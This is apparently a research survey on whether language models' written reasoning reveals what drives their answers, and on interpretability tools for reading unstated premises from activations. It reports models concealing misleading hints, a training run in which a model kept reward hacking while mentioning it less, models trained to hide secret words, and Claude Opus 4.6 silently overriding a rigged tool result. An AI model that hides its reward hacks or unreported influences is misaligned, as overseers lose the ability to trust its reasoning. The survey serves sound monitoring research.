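Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this design to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, notes that the models acknowledged hints as little as 25% of the time. Young's own study used 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six types of misleading hint, including supposed expert opinions, leaked information and details of how a grader would score the answer. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the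 hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

People who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases. The share of cases where the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Models mentioned expert opinions in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time, more often than any other type of hint.

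The 11.8% figure isn't a reliable measure of how often models hide an influence. Young counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including any that the model would have given without it. But words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear in long reasoning for unrelated reasons, which would make models look more open than they are. Young also cites related work in which the method of detecting acknowledgements changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

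*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes cases, found without planted hints, in which models took clearly illogical steps without saying so. When asked in a separate conversation to check its reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 answers in which people had confirmed such an error. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so its self-criticism was not very reliable.

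### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these experiments confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any short explanation of a network's computation has to omit something, but what it includes may still be accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models with planted hints. At least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the usual standard because they didn't mention the hint. The researchers then replaced each of these explanations with three dots. This changed over 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so in those cases the model had relied on its explanation even though the explanation didn't mention the hint.

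They also generated many explanations for each question to see whether any mentioned the hint. If c out of n explanations mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen explanations does is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For hints from a professor, Gemma-3-4B's average was close to 90% with 16 explanations. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra explanations barely helped with hints hidden in metadata or visual patterns.

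This test is lenient. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. An auditor who reads only one explanation would usually find no mention of the hint. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is sound, but it is little help to someone looking for a hidden premise, because an accurate explanation can still omit the premise.

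Another test erases knowledge from the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's parameters to remove the information in one written step, then checked whether its answer changed. The answer often changed, but the steps that affected it were not necessarily the ones that people found plausible. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) extends the method by calculating the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.

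This is close to the reversal test needed for abduction, but so far the method has started from steps the model wrote down. An investigator would have to propose an unstated premise, such as "Iron conducts electricity", before applying the method to it.

### What about ordinary facts that the model leaves out?

Researchers plant hints so that they know what changed the answer. They don't know whether the model used an ordinary background fact, such as that whales are mammals. A model might also have reason to hide a planted hint, especially one from a leaked answer key, whereas it may leave out a background fact just because the fact seems too obvious to state.

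The closest thing to a test for such omissions is in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a language model to score written reasoning for *coverage* on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the user could follow the reasoning to the answer without adding any non-trivial steps. On difficult problems that the tested models had solved, average coverage ranged from 95.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores fell when the researchers deleted important steps, so the scoring detects at least some omissions.

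But the standard depends on what the user already knows. If the user knows that whales are mammals, reasoning that omits this fact can still get full marks. Coverage also measures whether the written steps are enough to reach the answer, not whether the model used them. Emmons and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from faithfulness.

A more direct measure of faithfulness is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a test in which a predictor is given a model's answer and reasoning, then predicts its answer to a similar question. The score depends on how much the reasoning improves these predictions. This test would work well for background facts. If a model answers that whales have belly buttons because they are mammals, we should expect it to answer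 that the platypus has one too.

### When training puts pressure on what a model writes

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon about a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked for *reward hacks*, shortcuts that get a high score without doing the task as intended.

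Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the model kept hacking. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop.

If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while the number the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Much of the 61% drop would then have come from the model discussing its hacks more briefly or more vaguely.

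The run didn't contribute to any released model, and it concerned shortcuts, not background facts such as whales being mammals. Still, it shows that how much a model discloses can change without a corresponding change in what it does.

Even without such pressure, models learn from their training examples how much to write. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a network trained on artificial school mathematics. When the training solutions included only the quantities needed for the answer, 99.9% of the network's solutions did too. When every training solution included extra quantities, only 40% of the network's solutions contained none. A premise can therefore appear in the reasoning because of the style of the training examples, even if the answer didn't need it.

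### Do hard problems force models to show their reasoning?

Emmons and colleagues argue that written reasoning is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. The model then has to rely on the intermediate results it writes down, which a reader can also see. On an easier question, it may already have the answer and write a justification afterwards.

The high coverage scores are consistent with this, though there are no scores on easy tasks for comparison. Two-hop questions provide better evidence. Unless it wrote out the steps, GPT-4o could rarely combine two remembered facts without using shortcuts, so when it wrote them out and answered correctly, its answer probably depended on the intermediate fact. Emmons and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models that needed to write out their reasoning struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor.

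But a model's written reasoning isn't reliable just because the problem is difficult. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the share of correct answers with invalid written steps rose from 0.5% for problems with 15 operations to 7.5% for those with 20 and 31.6% for those with 23. Some of the invalid steps were errors of form, but on the hardest problems a correct answer was much weaker evidence of correct reasoning.

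A model can also write out its reasoning after it has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when nine open-weight models settled on an answer internally with when they wrote it. In the most common mismatch, a model had settled on its answer but kept writing as if it were still working it out. The measurement is indirect, the models were fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters), and some of the later text could have been useful checking.

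A hard problem may force a model to write down results that it can't keep track of silently, but each written step can still depend on easy facts that the model leaves out. In the VeriCoT example, the model wrote down Charlie's age but not the rule for calculating it. Similarly, a model working through a long argument about marine animals might never write that whales are mammals.

As models improve, they will need to write down less. In the best cases, GPT-6 Astra can already chain about four or five remembered facts without writing out the steps. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. The blog post *anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that this technique can make chains of thought less faithful. It adds that, according to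 the original report, this had not yet been a problem in practice with Astra.

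## Can the unstated facts be read from a model's internal activity?

A model that silently chains remembered facts may not mention them in its answer or written reasoning, but it still has to compute with them. A model with 60 layers that reads a 20-token question computes 1,200 activations, one for each token at each layer, and each is a list of several thousand numbers. In the first layers, an activation encodes little more than the token at its position. In the last layer, it encodes the model's prediction of the next token. If the model works out an intermediate fact, that fact should be encoded in the layers between them.

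An investigator has to detect the fact in the activations and show that the answer depended on it. Some methods only detect the fact.

### Reading words from the middle layers

A language model's last step is to multiply the final activation by a fixed matrix W, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies this step early. It takes the activation h from layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final one:

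probabilities = softmax(W · norm(hₗ)),

where norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The investigator then reads off the most probable tokens. The method needs no training.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used it on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten and carbon, with a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. The models wrote only the total. Inside DeepSeek V3, the first atomic number appeared mostly at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both atomic numbers still appeared but the total did not, so the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them.

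Across four kinds of task, the intermediate values were among the top two decoded tokens in 35 to 85% of cases. When a language model picked the likely values from the top 50 tokens, the share rose to between 82 and 94%. This gain depended on the right values being in the list, so the language model wasn't just guessing from the type of task.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the models used what was stored at the dots. They took pairs of questions that differed in one fact and copied the stored vectors for the dots from the first question into the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in DeepSeek's ranking of possible answers to the second. It became the model's answer 13% of the time, so the dots influenced the answer but rarely determined it alone.

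The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers because the network encodes information differently there. A direction that means "mammal" in the last layer may mean something else in a middle layer.

### Tracing a path to the answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used a more elaborate method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The method breaks activations into *features*, directions that each tend to correspond to one recognizable concept. It then builds an *attribution graph* for a single prompt, which estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

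When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represented "Texas" as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". The researchers could see and manipulate this step. The unstated premise is that Dallas is in Texas, and the graph shows where it enters the calculation. The same paper found that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, as Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, so these steps don't seem tied to particular words.

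An attribution graph is still an estimate. The researchers treated their graphs as hypotheses and tested them by changing activations and checking how the output changed. The method is also slow because someone has to work out what each feature means.

### The Jacobian lens and the spider

In July 2026, Anthropic published a lens that corrects for the differences between layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from what happens when someone slightly changes an activation in a middle layer. The change spreads upwards and shifts the final activations at that position and all later ones. A table called the *Jacobian* records how much each number in a final activation shifts for a small change in each number in the middle one. The researchers averaged this table over many positions in 1,000 texts:

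Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over positions t and t′ ≥ t.

The *Jacobian lens* multiplies an activation by this average before applying the model's last step:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ)).

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The averaging is meant to find what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, rather than its effect in one text. The two lenses agree closely in the last layers. In roughly the first third of the network, even the Jacobian lens produces mostly noise. Correcting with Jₗ doesn't always matter much. For example, Brauer and colleagues found the two lenses within two points of each other on DeepSeek V3's sums.

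In the best-known example, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs ..." and the model answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, points out that this doesn't prove the model used "spider" to reach its answer. The model could be computing the answer elsewhere, and the lens could be picking up a by-product.

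So the researchers swapped the spider for an ant. The lens gives each token its own direction v, and an activation can be written as

h = a · v(spider) + b · v(ant) + everything else.

They swapped a and b at every position, left everything else unchanged and let the model continue. Its answer changed from 8 to 6. The later layers evidently retrieved the number of legs for whichever animal was represented in their input.

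Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful if the answer matching the replacement became the model's top choice. This happened in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the spider direction simply contains a little of "8" and the ant direction a little of "6". Swapping the intermediate concepts, such as spider for ant, took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

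A failed swap is hard to interpret because the model may have memorised the whole answer without using the intermediate concept, or the lens may have the wrong direction for that concept. In a broader test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 types of question, and 76 of 192 swaps worked. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Most failures came where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

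Swapping "spider" for "ant" removes one concept and inserts another, so a successful swap shows that later layers use the inserted concept. It doesn't rule out that the model also remembered the original answer directly and that the inserted "ant" overrode this memory. Removing a concept without replacing it is a better test of whether the model needed it. When researchers removed the most active lens directions at every position, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but Anthropic reports that its multi-step reasoning performance fell almost to zero. This is strong evidence that such reasoning generally depends on these directions, but it doesn't establish whether any particular answer did.

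### Which part of the representation matters?

The lens might read only a small and unimportant part of what the model knows about spiders. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 90 two-hop prompts by building a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that hinted at China in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate concepts. They split the result into a part made from 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance. They then swapped each part separately:

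| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to fit the swap |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The lens part of the representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original values | 6% |

The small part that the lens can read therefore produces most of the effect. The rest has some influence, but nearly all of it comes from changing the readable part in later layers. This is encouraging for auditors, at least for simple questions whose intermediate concept is already known.

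Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, but in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### From a word to a premise

The answer about the spider depends on the premises that the animal that spins webs is a spider and that spiders have eight legs. The lens shows only the word that connects them, "spider", so the investigator has to supply both premises.

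Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens produces an unstructured list. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them, though a reader can easily guess. But a readout of "whale", "mammal" and "fish" would fit both a model that classes whales as mammals and one that classes them as fish. The lens also has only one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The researchers have extended the method to longer phrases, but they expect others can improve on it.

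Some hidden premises are hard to recognise from isolated words. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt entirely in English. The replies seemed to depend on the premise that the user was really a Russian speaker. Anthropic's researchers found this premise with a method that describes activations in sentences.

### Describing an activation in sentences

A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two models. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made both from copies of the model they were studying.

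They first trained the pair on summaries of text written by another Claude model, because otherwise the verbalizer produced nonsense. They then trained both models to reduce

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller error. Nobody tells it what the activation means. The researchers report its success as the share of variance explained:

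1 − error / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The pairs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt and long before the model replied. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such examples. The method recovered a false premise and helped explain where it came from.

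Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the output. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

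The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. Since the edit didn't insert any odd numbers, the description had probably captured what the model assumed about the reward. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt.

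The main weakness of the descriptions is that they contain invented details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading it, but that won't show whether the model relied on an unstated fact, such as that whales are mammals.

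### Asking about an activation

An *activation oracle* answers questions about an activation instead of describing it unprompted. An auditor might ask it, "What kind of animal does the model take a whale to be?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). The tasks included answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes/no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the activation. This training is supervised, whereas an autoencoder learns mainly by reconstruction.

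Researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word was stored in the model's parameters. An oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading model internals. On another task, where models followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. These results matter for hidden premises because the oracles recovered knowledge that the input didn't contain, without having trained on activations from the tested models.

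A question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model has inferred that the user is Russian could answer yes because that sounds plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. For this reason, they consider an unprompted description better evidence.

Oracles can also learn not to report something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models that were each hiding one of five secret words. Training an oracle on the model hiding "leaf" made it worse at finding "leaf" rather than better. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 35% for oracles trained on models hiding the same word. A simple classifier could still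 detect the word inside the oracle in that last case, so an auditor can't conclude that a fact is absent just because an oracle doesn't report it.

### Whose knowledge does a description contain?

The model that writes a description can draw on its own knowledge. If it detects that an activation concerns whales and belly buttons, it could add that whales are mammals whether or not the activation encodes this. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* examines whether a description reveals anything that only the activation could have supplied.

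Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains. They examined a model trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, and the descriptions sometimes named the study, even though the autoencoder's training texts never mentioned it. But the autoencoder had started as a copy of the examined model, so it had the same knowledge in its parameters, and the name may have come from there rather than from the activation. The researchers interpret the result as drawing out what the examined model knew. This makes the method useful for finding out what a model knows, but less useful for finding out what it used in a particular answer.

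Their reply to the general objection is that the verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less information from which to draw its own conclusions than a model given the whole conversation. They present this as speculation, but later work gives it some support.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did arithmetic with activations, for example subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman". At the most informative position, the verbalizer's descriptions of the result named the expected word ("queen") 80 to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even where descriptions of the third word's activation alone never named the expected word, descriptions of the combined activation named it 77 to 82% of the time. This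 would be hard to explain if the verbalizer were just elaborating on a topic.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide further evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They had the small model Qwen3-8B guess the native language of essay writers, the age group of bloggers and the period of old books. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed more accurately when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the texts. The verbalizer, which wrote the descriptions, was also made from Qwen3-8B, so the descriptions contained information the same model couldn't reliably report when it read the text.

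Denamganaï (2026) is more pessimistic, and proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* that a good reconstruction score can't guarantee a true description. Suppose a verbalizer always swapped the words "fish" and "mammal". If the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the score would be the same, but human readers would be misled.

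Such private codes don't seem to be the main problem in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in one of two autoencoders, but both did badly on a more practical test.

In that test, a language model read a description and tried to pick out a true account of a conversation from false ones that differed in one or two claims. A score of 0% means the description helped no more than a description of something else, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The descriptions scored 12% for one studied model and about 25% for the other, while the conversation itself scored 92 to 100%. An oracle's answers scored 19%, and the logit lens scored at most 7%. The descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from. They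 seem to get the subject right but lose details, such as the difference between "whales are mammals" and "whales are fish".

### Improving the descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing made three changes to the autoencoder. They supplied the verbalizer with activations from 28 layers instead of one, added a summary of the activations at earlier positions, and ended with a short period of training that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The new version did better on most of their tests and made substantially fewer false claims about the text. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which made them less likely to be wrong.

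Longer training didn't always improve the descriptions. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to answer mathematics problems immediately, and a judge checked whether the description mentioned a method the model could plausibly have used. Scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Evidently, the details that help rebuild an activation aren't always useful to an auditor.

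Blasi Núñez and colleagues extended the method to changes between models. For each model trained to hide a secret word, they subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, and descriptions of the differences revealed most of the words. Training the autoencoder further on such differences improved its results on models it hadn't seen before. They also found that an autoencoder usually still works after light fine-tuning of the model it describes, so auditors may not have to train a new one for every version.

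### Detecting a fact and showing that it mattered

A model can represent a fact clearly without using it for a given task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text didn't name, such as Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

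In the whale example, detection would be even weaker evidence, because the word "mammal" is already in the input. Finding it in the activations might show only that the model had processed the rule. A better test would include the rules that mammals have belly buttons and fish don't, then replace the representation of "mammal" with that of "fish" where the model processes the word "whale". If the answer changed from "true" to "false", the model probably relied on its classification of whales.

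Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a similar gap in GPT-2, a very small early model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some features tracked a particular name very closely, and removing one weakened the model's preference for that name. But with fifteen of these features removed at once, the model still got 98% of the prompts right. The features that tracked names most selectively tended to have less effect on the answer. When the sentences were reworded, the features still responded to the names but affected the answer considerably less.

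Getting a description to identify what caused an answer is even harder. Denamganaï asked models the same questions with and without misleading hints to find out when a hint changed the answer. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect the hint's influence, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing used a similar test and found that their improvements made little difference. They also cite a study in which several methods of reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. The probe's success shows that activations contain some of this information, at least in the models Denamganaï tested.

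The methods therefore do different jobs:

| Method | What it can detect | How it can show that the answer depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Single words, mostly in later layers | Only with a separate intervention, such as copying stored vectors |
| Attribution graph | Concepts and the route between them, for one prompt | Estimates each step's effect, which researchers confirm by changing the step |
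| Jacobian lens | Single words, from about a third of the way up | Swapping or removing the word's direction |
| Natural language autoencoder | Whole statements, some of them invented | Editing the description and steering the model with the difference |
| Activation oracle | Whatever the auditor asks about, apart from its blind spots | Only with a separate intervention |

A case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the methods can work together. The model had to use a calculation tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had rigged the tool to return 492. The model silently overrode the tool, reporting 491 without mentioning the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and returned to that figure when answering. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which showed that the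 answer drew on both numbers but more strongly on the one the model had calculated itself.
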